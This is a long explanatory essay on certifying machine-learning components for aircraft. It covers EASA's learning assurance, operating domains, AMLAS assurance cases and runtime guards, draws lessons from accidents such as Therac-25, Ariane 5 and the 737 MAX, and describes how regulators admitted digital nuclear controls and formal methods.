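The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a replacement called learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA defines learning assurance as the planned, systematic work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The learned component should then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle data that was not used to train it, and remain reliable when conditions vary. Engineers would keep the usual methods for the aircraft system as a whole. For the learned component, they would examine the data, the training and the results.

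The W-shaped process adds a second V to the V-model described earlier. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain how it works in the draft of a new international standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which an American and a European body are writing together. For the runway network, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. Engineers decide what the network must do and use hazard analysis to establish how serious a wrong answer would be.
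2. They write requirements for the learned component, including the conditions in which it will operate.
3. A data team collects and labels images and divides them into separate sets for training the network, for comparing versions during development, and for the final test.
4. Developers design and train the network.
5. Verifiers check both the data and the trained network against the requirements.
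6. Programmers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and follow DO-178C as they do so.
7. Engineers check that the converted network still performs as well as the trained one, then test it as part of the aircraft system.

Steps 2 to 5 make up the first V, and steps 6 and 7 the second. DO-178C is still used to make sure that the code on the aircraft matches its design, a purpose it serves well. The new evidence comes from the earlier steps, which determine whether the design is good.

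Step 7 matters because developers train networks on powerful machines, and an aircraft's computer may have to store the weights less precisely. A weight rounded to eight bits, for example, can take only 256 values. The rounding errors are small, but they could add up and change the network's answer in a borderline case.

One of EASA's objectives requires developers to put a number on how much worse the network might perform on new data. A simple way is to use test images that played no part in training. If a network makes errors on a share e of n such images, there is a standard bound on its true error rate that holds with 95% confidence:

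true error rate ≤ e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With errors on 2% of 10,000 images, this gives 2% + 1.2% = 3.2%. The formula works for a network of any size, but it assumes that the test images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the images the network will process in service. Both assumptions would be false for 10,000 frames taken on a single sunny afternoon.

EASA acknowledged that current technology might not be able to meet some of its objectives. It therefore said it would initially accept learned components only at level C and below, or only at level D if the network had learned from unlabelled data.

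### A declared operating domain

Because the bound depends on the conditions of use, developers have to declare those conditions as an operating domain. For a runway network, the domain might cover distance, height, approach angle, time of day, visibility and the state of the runway surface. Developers then need to show that their data cover the domain without gaps that matter for safety.

One way is to divide the domain into cells and collect data for each. If the developers split each of those six factors into five ranges, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. To show by the rule of three that the network fails on fewer than one image in 1,000 in every cell, they would need 3,000 images per cell without a failure, or about 47 million images. With ten factors, the total rises to about 29 billion. Developers can't collect that many, so they have to assume that a network that works on two similar images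 will also work on the images in between. The National Academies identify this kind of smoothness as an assumption on which safety depends, and one that some learning algorithms do not easily satisfy.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also expects developers to define how complete and accurate the data should be, check that the labels are correct, and look for gaps and bias. Developers must also keep records that link each version of the network to the raw data and training runs behind it. These records provide a new kind of traceability. If the network fails on wet runways, an engineer can check whether the training data contained enough of them, even though nobody can find the responsible weights.

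The hardest part may be deciding which factors to list. The National Academies describe a system that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by whether there was snow in the background. A developer who had not thought to vary the background could have tested it on thousands of pictures without noticing this. Testers can check for such a shortcut by changing the background and seeing whether the answer changes, but they have to suspect the background first. The National Academies recommend having several teams draw up requirements independently. Broad agreement suggests that the requirements are sound, although teams with similar training may overlook the same factor.

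EASA's guidance makes operating domains central but does not elaborate on how to define them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, therefore proposes its own method for doing so.

### Arguing that the component is safe enough

A developer who has completed every step still has to explain why the results make the network safe enough. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It provides templates for the part of an assurance case that deals with a learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. At each stage, developers write down a claim, the reasoning behind it and the evidence.

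For the runway network, the argument might start from the hazard that the aircraft lands beside the runway. The developers would derive and justify a limit on how far the network may misplace the centreline. They would then argue that the images are relevant to the intended airports, complete, correctly labelled and balanced between common and rare conditions. Finally, they would defend their choice of network and their tests, and explain how the aircraft would handle the network's errors.

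With the AMLAS templates, a reviewer who doubts that 200 images of snow-covered runways are enough can see which claim relies on them and how much of the argument fails if they are inadequate. However, a developer could fill in every template with weak evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 drew on AMLAS.

### A simple guard around a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby propose another approach, putting a conventional guard around the network. Brat and Pai's NASA guidance on this technique, called runtime assurance, has separate recommendations for a monitor, which checks for problems, and a backup, which can take over. If both are simple enough for engineers to verify by established methods, much of the safety argument no longer depends on the network.

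Suppose a network steers an aircraft after landing along a runway 45 metres wide, so each edge is 22.5 metres from the centreline. The guard uses a separate radio signal to measure the aircraft's distance from the centreline. If the aircraft can drift sideways at up to 3 metres per second and the backup needs three seconds to stop the drift, the aircraft may drift another 9 metres after the guard intervenes. Engineers might allow 4 metres for half the width of the landing gear and 2 metres for errors in the signal. The guard must then take over before the aircraft is 22.5 − 9 − 4 − 2 = 7.5 metres off the centreline, a limit engineers can calculate without knowing how the network works.

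Each time the guard takes over, the sudden change of control carries some risk. If it takes over needlessly once in 1,000 landings and the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000, there will be about ten needless interventions for every useful one. Engineers could reduce needless interventions by widening the limit that triggers the guard, but this would leave the backup less room to recover.

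The guard also needs an independent way to detect that something is wrong. A radio signal can provide this on a runway with a transmitter. But if developers want the network because the runway has no transmitter, they may have nothing simple to compare the network's output with. AVSI, an aerospace industry research group, has asked whether simple monitors can work for all uses of machine learning, and under what conditions they cannot.

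*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA-sponsored report on work done between 2021 and 2024, assesses guards and plans for handling in-flight failures. It treats guards as one part of a solution and recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. It also recommends more research on monitoring AI in real time and on how people work with it. The FAA published the report in June 2026, nearly two years after the work ended, so it may not reflect the most recent methods.

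A guard may not make approval much easier. Aircraft designers can often assign a component a lower assurance level if independent parts of the system would contain its failure. EASA has initially ruled this out for items within a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a network therefore doesn't qualify for a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system.

### Can system design make up for incomplete testing?

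Critics can object that this new process still ultimately depends on how the network performs on test data. Much of the support for this objection comes from the National Academies. Mathematical methods can prove that some networks withstand certain small disturbances, such as a limited change in an image's pixels, but these methods do not scale to large networks, so verifiers have to rely on testing.

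Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on rare cases. Suppose 1% of the test images for an aircraft-landing network show snow, and the network is right on 60% of those and 99.5% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 99.1%. Setting a separate target for each scenario would expose this problem, but only for scenarios that someone had listed. The National Academies conclude that learned components do not yet meet the standards of safety-critical work, partly because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight.

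One proposal is that engineers should assume a neural network will make mistakes and design the rest of the system accordingly. When they set the network's accuracy target, they can weigh the cost of more data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down, turn up its headlights and keep well away from the object until it gets a clearer view.

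For this to work, the network's stated confidence has to match its accuracy, so that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Engineers check this on data too, so a similar objection applies. Confident mistakes are the main danger because they don't trigger the car to slow down. According to the National Academies, a separate detector for unfamiliar objects may not catch these mistakes, because networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task. An object that is unusual in some other way can therefore look familiar.

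The reply is therefore much stronger when the protection relies on data the network does not use. A guard with its own radio signal can catch an error the network makes with high confidence, and so can a pilot who sees the runway and has time to act. Without such independent data, careful design can reduce the consequences of errors but cannot show how often dangerous ones will occur. That frequency is the central question for a level A function, though it hardly matters for a level D adviser.

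### Where the new rules stand

Regulators disagree about how much the new standard should depend on process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft of ARP6983/ED-324 emphasises how developers made a network more than how the finished network behaves. The FAA would have developers set requirements for measurable properties, including expected error, confidence in an output and sensitivity to small changes in the input, then show that the deployed system meets them. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to an FAA meeting, the standard's committee called its own approach performance-based, so it and the FAA may be closer than this suggests.

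The FAA's preference is easier to defend at lower levels. Regulators generally want the kind of failure associated with level C to occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, developers could support a claim to meet this target with 300,000 failure-free hours, which a good simulator might provide, whereas they would need 3 billion at level A.

The first edition of the standard will stop at level C and cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. At the time, it aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European committee's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a meeting scheduled for 7 December. Supporting material and examples of how to apply the standard are due in June 2027.

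EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that these cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not published its responses, and the proposal was not in force.

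A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue this proposal in 2026, but EASA had not done so when Ryan wrote. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to networks that learn by trial and error and to systems that may operate without a person present.

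Manufacturers do not have to wait for these rules, since both authorities can agree on conditions for an individual product, as the FAA did with Collins. Some researchers are already working on level A. The FAA-sponsored *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), by Paul, Prince and colleagues, uses a runway alignment system to explore an alternative to DO-178C's long list of objectives. Developers would instead argue that a few "overarching properties" hold: the stated behaviour is what people need, the product behaves as stated, and anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. A neural network's developers would find the last property especially hard to show, for the same reason that they cannot trace its weights.

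## Accidents in which a check was dropped, skipped or too narrow

Accident investigations can show in detail what a missing check would have caught. The four accidents below involved a radiotherapy machine, a gas platform, a rocket and an airliner. In each case, people trusted software or a computer calculation that an established check should have tested, though none of the accidents involved machine learning.

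### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, because a metal filter absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

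The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless everything was in place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, explains that companies were beginning to think hardware backups were not worth the expense, or to trust software more than hardware.

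AECL's 1983 hazard analysis should have exposed the risk, but it left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, which turned out to mean 2,700 hours of use. By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a failure would exclude only failure rates above about one in 900 hours.

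In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the software checked for corrections during only part of that time and missed hers. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one prescribed. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received a radiation dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. The same sequence happened to a second patient in Tyler in April, and that patient also died.

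The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited the settings in unusual ways kept blowing fuses, because the machine's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The same error killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked these interlocks.

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, and the machines overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns, hospital staff ruled out an overdose partly because of this claim.

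A different software error caused a second Yakima patient's overdose in January 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then concluded that software alone could not keep the machine safe. Leveson and Turner report that the FDA required a hardware interlock on the turntable, and that AECL also added a circuit to stop the beam after one dangerous pulse. From 1990, US law required hospitals to report such incidents. The lesson about hardware spread more slowly, and thirty years later Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

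### Sleipner A: a hand check that relied on the computer

On 23 August 1991, workers in a fjord near Stavanger were lowering the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform into the water to test it. They heard a loud bang, and water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt, according to Lindberg, in *Sleipner A GBS*.

The structure had to float, so the designers could not make the walls much thicker and depended on precise calculations. A program divided the structure into 23,000 elements and calculated the forces on each, including shear forces, which make neighbouring parts of a wall slide past each other. Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) reported the operator's finding that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were only 53% of the correct values.

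A separate calculation overestimated how much shear the wall could withstand. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) expresses the wall's strength as the depth of water it could hold back. The wall needed to hold back 70 metres of water, or 105 with the usual safety margin. The design rules predicted that it would fail at 120 metres, but it failed at about 65.

Engineers checked some of the results by hand, at locations the software had identified as critical. Because the software underestimated the force and overestimated the strength, it did not flag the ends of the walls that failed. The hand check therefore depended on the calculation it was supposed to test. Using an AI to select which X-rays get a second reader, as on EDITH's triage days, carries a similar risk.

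Oil & Gas Journal reported that the operator, Statoil, found few independent evaluations of the computer results and thought the contractors' internal controls should have caught the errors. The formal quality assurance process, which Collins and colleagues describe as expensive, also missed them. The total loss was about $700 million.

Correcting the software would have taken a long time, and each day of lost gas production cost perhaps $1 million. The engineers therefore designed the replacement by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era. By the time new computer results were ready, builders had finished most of it. The new base had much more reinforcing steel and received its deck in April 1993. This is a good argument for keeping a simple independent calculation alongside a sophisticated one, and for keeping people who know how to do it. Better force estimates alone would not have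 been enough, since Statoil concluded that the failed joint also needed a separate analysis.

### Ariane 5: old software on a new flight path

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into the launch sequence of its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

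1. A routine for aligning the units before launch kept running after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this made it easier to restart a late countdown. Ariane 5 did not need it, but engineers kept it so that the rockets would have common software.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that speed became too large for the program to convert.
3. The backup unit shut down. The active unit had identical software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later.
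4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they thought the other three would stay within safe limits. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used Ariane 5's flight path to check that assumption.

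Two kinds of test could have revealed the problem. The supplier could have fed simulated flight data into the unit, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. Engineers originally planned to include the real units in the full flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to simulate the units instead. The Board considered their reasons technically valid but thought it risky to assume that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. When investigators later ran the software with the actual flight path, it failed in the same way.

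According to the Board, the engineers presumably thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. Keeping the software was cautious only if they also repeated the tests for the new rocket. A hospital would make the same mistake if it installed AI software based only on results from another hospital with different scanners and patients.

The Board praised the completeness and traceability of the project's documents, but their volume had helped to keep outside reviewers from noticing the decision about the unprotected variables. The Board made 14 recommendations, including tests of the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. It also wanted outsiders to review the substance of arguments, "rather than check that verifications have been made". Furniss, a journalist who covered the inquiry, reported that the changes could cost up to $320 million and delay the next flight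 well into 1997.

### Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard analysis that relied on the pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

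In its hazard analysis, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating, which determined how strict the design's safety requirements would be, was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes Boeing's test of this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Pilots in a simulator had to respond when the stabiliser moved without their command, but Boeing did not simulate a sensor failure, which would also have made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings.

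The pilots in the simulator therefore had a simpler problem than the pilots on the accident flights. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, the crew regained control only with help from a third pilot travelling in the flight deck. Boeing's assumption was consistent with official guidance, and the company used it for all its models. Anyone who expects a radiologist to catch an AI's mistakes is making a similar assumption, and should test it in conditions as distracting as those in a real clinic.

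Certification should have brought in a more sceptical view, but the FAA had delegated much of it to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that one of these employees raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

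Four of these employees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported "undue pressure". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its broader judgements may be partisan, but many of these details come from Boeing's records.

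The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification the following month.

### Has verification really never failed?

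Bloomfield and Rushby claim that accidents to modern aircraft have come from poorly validated requirements and never from failed verification. The 737 MAX crashes largely fit this claim, because MCAS responded to the sensor as its designers specified. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that MCAS violated Boeing's internal guideline that the system should not interfere with recovery from a dive.

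An alert for disagreement between the two sensors also did not work on most of the fleet, although it was part of the certified design. Those aircraft failed verification in the basic sense that they did not match their approved design. It is unclear whether a working alert would have changed the outcome of either flight.

Qantas Flight 72 supports the claim more clearly. In October 2008, a data unit on an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth sent brief false readings of the angle of attack, the same measurement that was later wrong in the MCAS accidents. The flight-control software had a rule for ignoring such spikes by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but it could accept another spike as real if it arrived just as that period ended. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people but killing no one. Australian investigators concluded that the rule itself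 was inadequate, not its implementation. They never established exactly why the data unit produced the spikes, so a verification failure there remains possible.

The crash of an Airbus A400M near Seville in May 2015 is harder to reconcile with the claim. During installation of the engine software, someone accidentally erased data that three of the four engines needed to interpret their power output. After take-off the crew could not control those engines normally, and four of the six people on board died. The design included this data, so a check of the finished aircraft against its specification should have found that it was missing. The claim holds only if it excludes military aircraft on test flights, or if "verification" means checking the design but not the installation.

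The table applies the same two questions to all six cases.

| Case | Did the product meet its specification? | Was the specification adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | No, the software missed corrections | No, it left safety largely to software |
| Sleipner A | No, the wall was too weak | Apparently |
| Ariane 5 | Largely | No, it omitted the new flight path |
| 737 MAX | Partly, since an alert did not work | No, it allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor |
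| Qantas 72 | The flight-control software did | No, the rule for false readings had a gap |
| A400M | No, three engines lacked data | Doubtful, since the crew reportedly had no warning before take-off |

Some of these answers are debatable, because almost any design error can be classified as a missing requirement, and a claim that depends so much on classification is difficult to refute. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blamed specification and design errors in the software, while Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) treated the accident as a case study in system engineering.

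The narrower claim that investigators have not traced a passenger aircraft crash to code that failed to meet its requirements seems sound. Evidence from outside aviation is similar. Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents came from errors in requirements, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors.

This doesn't mean that companies can safely cut back on verification. Verification may have a good record in aviation because companies put so much work into it, and the Therac-25 accidents show what can happen with much less. But the record suggests that extra effort would help most in other steps. Bloomfield and Rushby regard hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case as the most important and failure-prone. An AI tool that reviews code faster would save money on a step that already works well, so it would make aircraft safer mainly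 if the company spent some of the savings on those three steps.

The four main cases also suggest which kinds of checks deserve the most weight. A hardware interlock, a separate hand calculation, a test with the real flight path and a comparison with a second sensor would each have provided information that did not depend on the mistaken assumption. Further review of the same documents would probably have helped less.

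### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can provide strong evidence of how a particular failure happened. The Ariane investigators reproduced the failure on the ground. Collins and colleagues used a different computer model to predict that the Sleipner wall would fail under 62 metres of water, and it actually failed at 65 metres. It is much harder to show from such cases that dropping a check makes accidents more likely in general.

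Accident investigators study projects that failed, so their reports don't give a failure rate. Suppose 1,000 projects skip a review and 10 of them end in accidents, while 9,000 projects keep it and 90 end in accidents. The accident rate is 1% in both groups. Yet all 10 reports from the first group could truthfully mention the missing review, and a reader who saw only those reports might conclude that skipping it was dangerous. To tell whether the review helps, someone would have to count the successful projects too and make sure the two groups were otherwise similar.

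Accident reports also can't show how many accidents a check prevented. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board called the review process a contributory factor in the failure, but said that reviews on a project of that size successfully deal with "literally thousands" of problems. Anyone who judged the reviews by the accident alone would overlook nearly all the problems they dealt with. People may not even realise that a safeguard is working. The students in Chicago had been blowing fuses since their centre acquired the Therac-20, but nobody knew that the machine was preventing overdoses until a physicist investigated after the Tyler accidents.

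Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Engineers on a large project raise many concerns, most of which do not lead to a crash. Investigators know afterwards which concern mattered and can search the records for it, as the House committee's staff could with 600,000 pages. A manager who had to act on every concern that seemed equally serious might never finish an aircraft. Boeing should still have passed on the test pilot's result, but it is hard to say how many other warnings deserved the same treatment.

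The quality of the evidence also varies. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. Statoil investigated the loss of its own platform. Reports on failures of medical AI already in use have many of the same limitations.

Finally, accident investigators usually recommend more checks without estimating the total expense and delay for all the projects that would have to carry them out. For Ariane 5, the checks mainly meant spending more money and launching later. When a check delays an effective medical treatment, some patients may die waiting for it, and accident investigations will not count those deaths.

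## How regulators admitted earlier technologies, and what the delays cost

Regulators eventually accepted digital safety controls in US nuclear plants, new methods of developing aircraft software, and the software that medical device makers use in their factories. These cases give some idea of what is lost while waiting for approval. Each time, regulators kept the purpose of the existing checks but gave companies new ways to achieve it.

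### One software fault in every channel

A reactor's protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling if they become dangerous. Designers give the system several channels that do the same job, so that one breakdown cannot disable it. This works well for parts that wear out, such as relays, because they seldom all fail at once. But if the channels all run the same program, an input that exposes a fault in one may expose it in all of them.

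Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it has been a worry in reactor protection since the mid-1960s. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), by the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says the risk is less of a concern with analogue controls, which do not use software and cannot combine as many functions in one system.

The NRC settled its main policy on digital controls in 1993. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, applicants had to work out what would happen if a shared fault occurred at the same time. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed another means of protection that was unlikely to have the same fault. Operators also needed independent displays and manual controls. In effect, the policy treated a software failure as certain because nobody could estimate its likelihood. In 2022 NRC staff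 still lacked the experience to estimate it with confidence.

The staff proposed a way around this problem, and the Commission approved it in May 2023. Applicants may now show that a common-cause failure would add little risk even on pessimistic assumptions. Suppose an accident that requires the protection system happens once in 10,000 years, and other measures would prevent damage to the reactor core 99% of the time. Even if the software always failed, it would add at most one case of core damage per million years. A plant might then do without a second automatic system, but the NRC kept the requirement for independent manual controls.

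### Why plants kept analogue controls

In January 2026 the NRC approved a digital protection system for the two reactors at Limerick, Pennsylvania. The NRC (2026) calls Limerick the first operating plant with permission to replace multiple analogue safety systems with a single digital one. Oconee, in South Carolina, has a better claim to the first large-scale digital safety upgrade at an operating US plant, though World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* describes Limerick's upgrade that way. The NRC (2010) approved an integrated digital system at Oconee 16 years earlier, for both reactor shutdown and emergency safeguards.

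Oconee shows that plants could install digital protection under the rules, though the rules may have made it unattractive. In May 2000 the NRC cleared the basic equipment for use in US plants. Duke Energy submitted its application for Oconee in January 2008, received approval two years later and finished installation in 2013. NS Energy, a trade publication, put the cost at about $300 million for three reactors.

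*Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2023) reports that regulatory barriers "largely precluded" modernising the most important safety controls. Even after the NRC streamlined its review, companies were reluctant to be the first to try it on a reactor protection system. Hunton, England and colleagues worked for a government laboratory that promotes such upgrades and for Constellation, which owns the Limerick nuclear plant, so they had an interest in easier licensing. But they acknowledge that the old systems had "performed their functions admirably", which is a good reason not to replace them.

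Companies could often digitise equipment with no safety role more easily than protection systems. Duke upgraded such equipment at Oconee without changing the plant's licence, according to the industry magazine POWER. Protection systems therefore tended to stay analogue, while spare parts became harder to find and maintenance more expensive.

Some other countries seem to have moved sooner, which suggests that the US could have moved faster. Enzinna, Jockenhövel-Barttfeld and colleagues (2014), who worked for the manufacturer of the equipment used at Oconee, reported in *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures* that the equipment had 20 years of operating experience across 60 plants in 11 countries. The first of those plants must have started using it around 1994, about 17 years before Duke first installed it at Oconee in 2011, although not all of them necessarily used it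 for reactor protection.

But that record is still too short to establish very low failure rates. Twenty years at 60 plants is at most 1,200 plant-years. By the rule of three, even a record with no common-cause failures would rule out only rates above about one per 400 plant-years.

### What the Limerick review found

Constellation applied in September 2022 and waited 39 months for approval. NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) lists 30 supplementary letters from the company. One replaced the entire application because Constellation had mistakenly included confidential information in the public version, so the regulator did not cause all of the paperwork.

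The engineers assumed that a software fault would disable every function of the main digital system, so they added a second automatic system on a different platform and wired the manual shutdown buttons to bypass the main software. This resembles the two-channel argument described earlier, although neither digital channel is simple enough to presume perfect.

Both systems send commands to many of the same pumps and valves through small electronic modules that determine which command takes priority. If all the modules failed together, operators could not use either system to start the emergency cooling pumps from the control room.

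Constellation argued that the modules had no hidden design faults. Engineers had simulated the logic of the modules' chip in 2015, and Constellation said further simulations in 2025 had covered every combination of inputs. A mathematical tool then confirmed that the chip's circuit design matched the simulated logic.

NRC staff found that the 2025 tests had left out some inputs, and that simulation could not fully test some of the requirements. The company also had not shown that anyone had tested a finished chip with unexpected inputs, which NRC guidance recommends. The staff concluded that the tests had made a shared fault much less likely but had not ruled it out. Although an independent reviewer had caught an overstated claim about testing, the staff approved the design after also considering its self-diagnostics and the other controls that operators could use.

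### Was the NRC's caution justified?

The best evidence in favour comes from Turkey Point, a Florida plant with two reactors. In late 1991 its owner installed four digital sequencers, which start emergency equipment in the right order. Each normally tested itself continuously, in a cycle of about 16 hours. If a real emergency signal arrived, the sequencer was supposed to abandon the test and respond.

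NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995), a report the plant's owner filed, describes a November 1994 test in which one sequencer received an emergency signal but failed to start its pump. Engineers found the same software defect in all four sequencers. It could block a valid signal during five of the self-test's hour-long steps. The designer and an independent verifier had both missed the defect, and testers had not tried real signals during every step.

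In some accidents at its own reactor, each sequencer had a 25% chance of not responding. Both sequencers for one reactor would fail to respond about 6% of the time if their self-tests ran at unrelated times, but 25% of the time if the tests ran at the same times. In the latter case, the second sequencer would add no protection against this defect. Operators could presumably have started the pumps by hand, and the defect did not affect accidents in which the plant also lost outside power.

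The failure at Turkey Point supports the NRC's insistence on a different backup and on tests of the whole system. Because the self-test disabled the sequencers there, it also raises some unease about relying on self-diagnostics at Limerick.

More recent data are harder to interpret. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) identified 43 digital failures, 20 of them involving software, among 1,580 US event reports from 2016 to 2023. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6% of the total. A shutdown usually costs the owner money without endangering anyone. Liu and colleagues also cite a study of events from 2005 to 2015 that found 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures.

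These counts show that common-cause failures occur in practice, but not that digital controls are less safe than analogue ones. That comparison would require knowing how many devices of each kind were in use and for how long, which the databases do not consistently record.

The evidence for requiring a separate backup is therefore stronger than the evidence for leaving so many plants with analogue controls. The NRC could arguably have kept the backup requirement and still made licensing more predictable much sooner.

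### Mathematical proof in place of some aircraft tests

Aviation took in new software methods with less disruption. The industry began revising DO-178B, the 1992 guidelines, in 2005 and published DO-178C in late 2011. Three supplements adapted the guidelines to particular methods without replacing their objectives:

- **DO-331** covers model-based development, in which engineers design a function as a diagram or mathematical model and may generate the code from it.
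- **DO-332** covers object-oriented code, in which a program may choose between versions of a function while it is running. A test of one version may say little about the others.
- **DO-333** covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a required property.

DO-333 is the clearest example of a regulator accepting a substitute for an established check. Consider a function that limits the command to an aircraft's elevator, the surface that tilts the nose up or down, to between −25 and +15 degrees. For an input x, the output should be

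- −25 if x is below −25
- x if x is between −25 and 15
- 15 if x is above 15.

A tester would try values near the limits and a few in between. A proof tool instead examines the logic of the code and shows that the output is correct for every permitted x. If the programmer typed 51 instead of 15, the proof would fail. Tests could not cover every input to a large program.

However, a proof shows only that the program meets the requirement as written. If engineers wrote only that the output must stay between −25 and +15, a program that always returned zero would pass, even though the pilot could not use the elevator. Engineers who replace tests with proof also lose structural coverage, so they need another way to find missing requirements. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes four activities that DO-333 puts in place of structural coverage.

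| Activity | What engineers must show | In the elevator example |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Each requirement has a proof, and every assumption behind it is justified | The input really is always a valid number |
| Complete | The requirements define the output for every input | The three cases leave no gap and do not conflict |
| Data flow | Outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Cabin temperature cannot change the elevator command |
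| Extraneous code | A review has looked for code that no requirement calls for | No unused test routine remains in the program |

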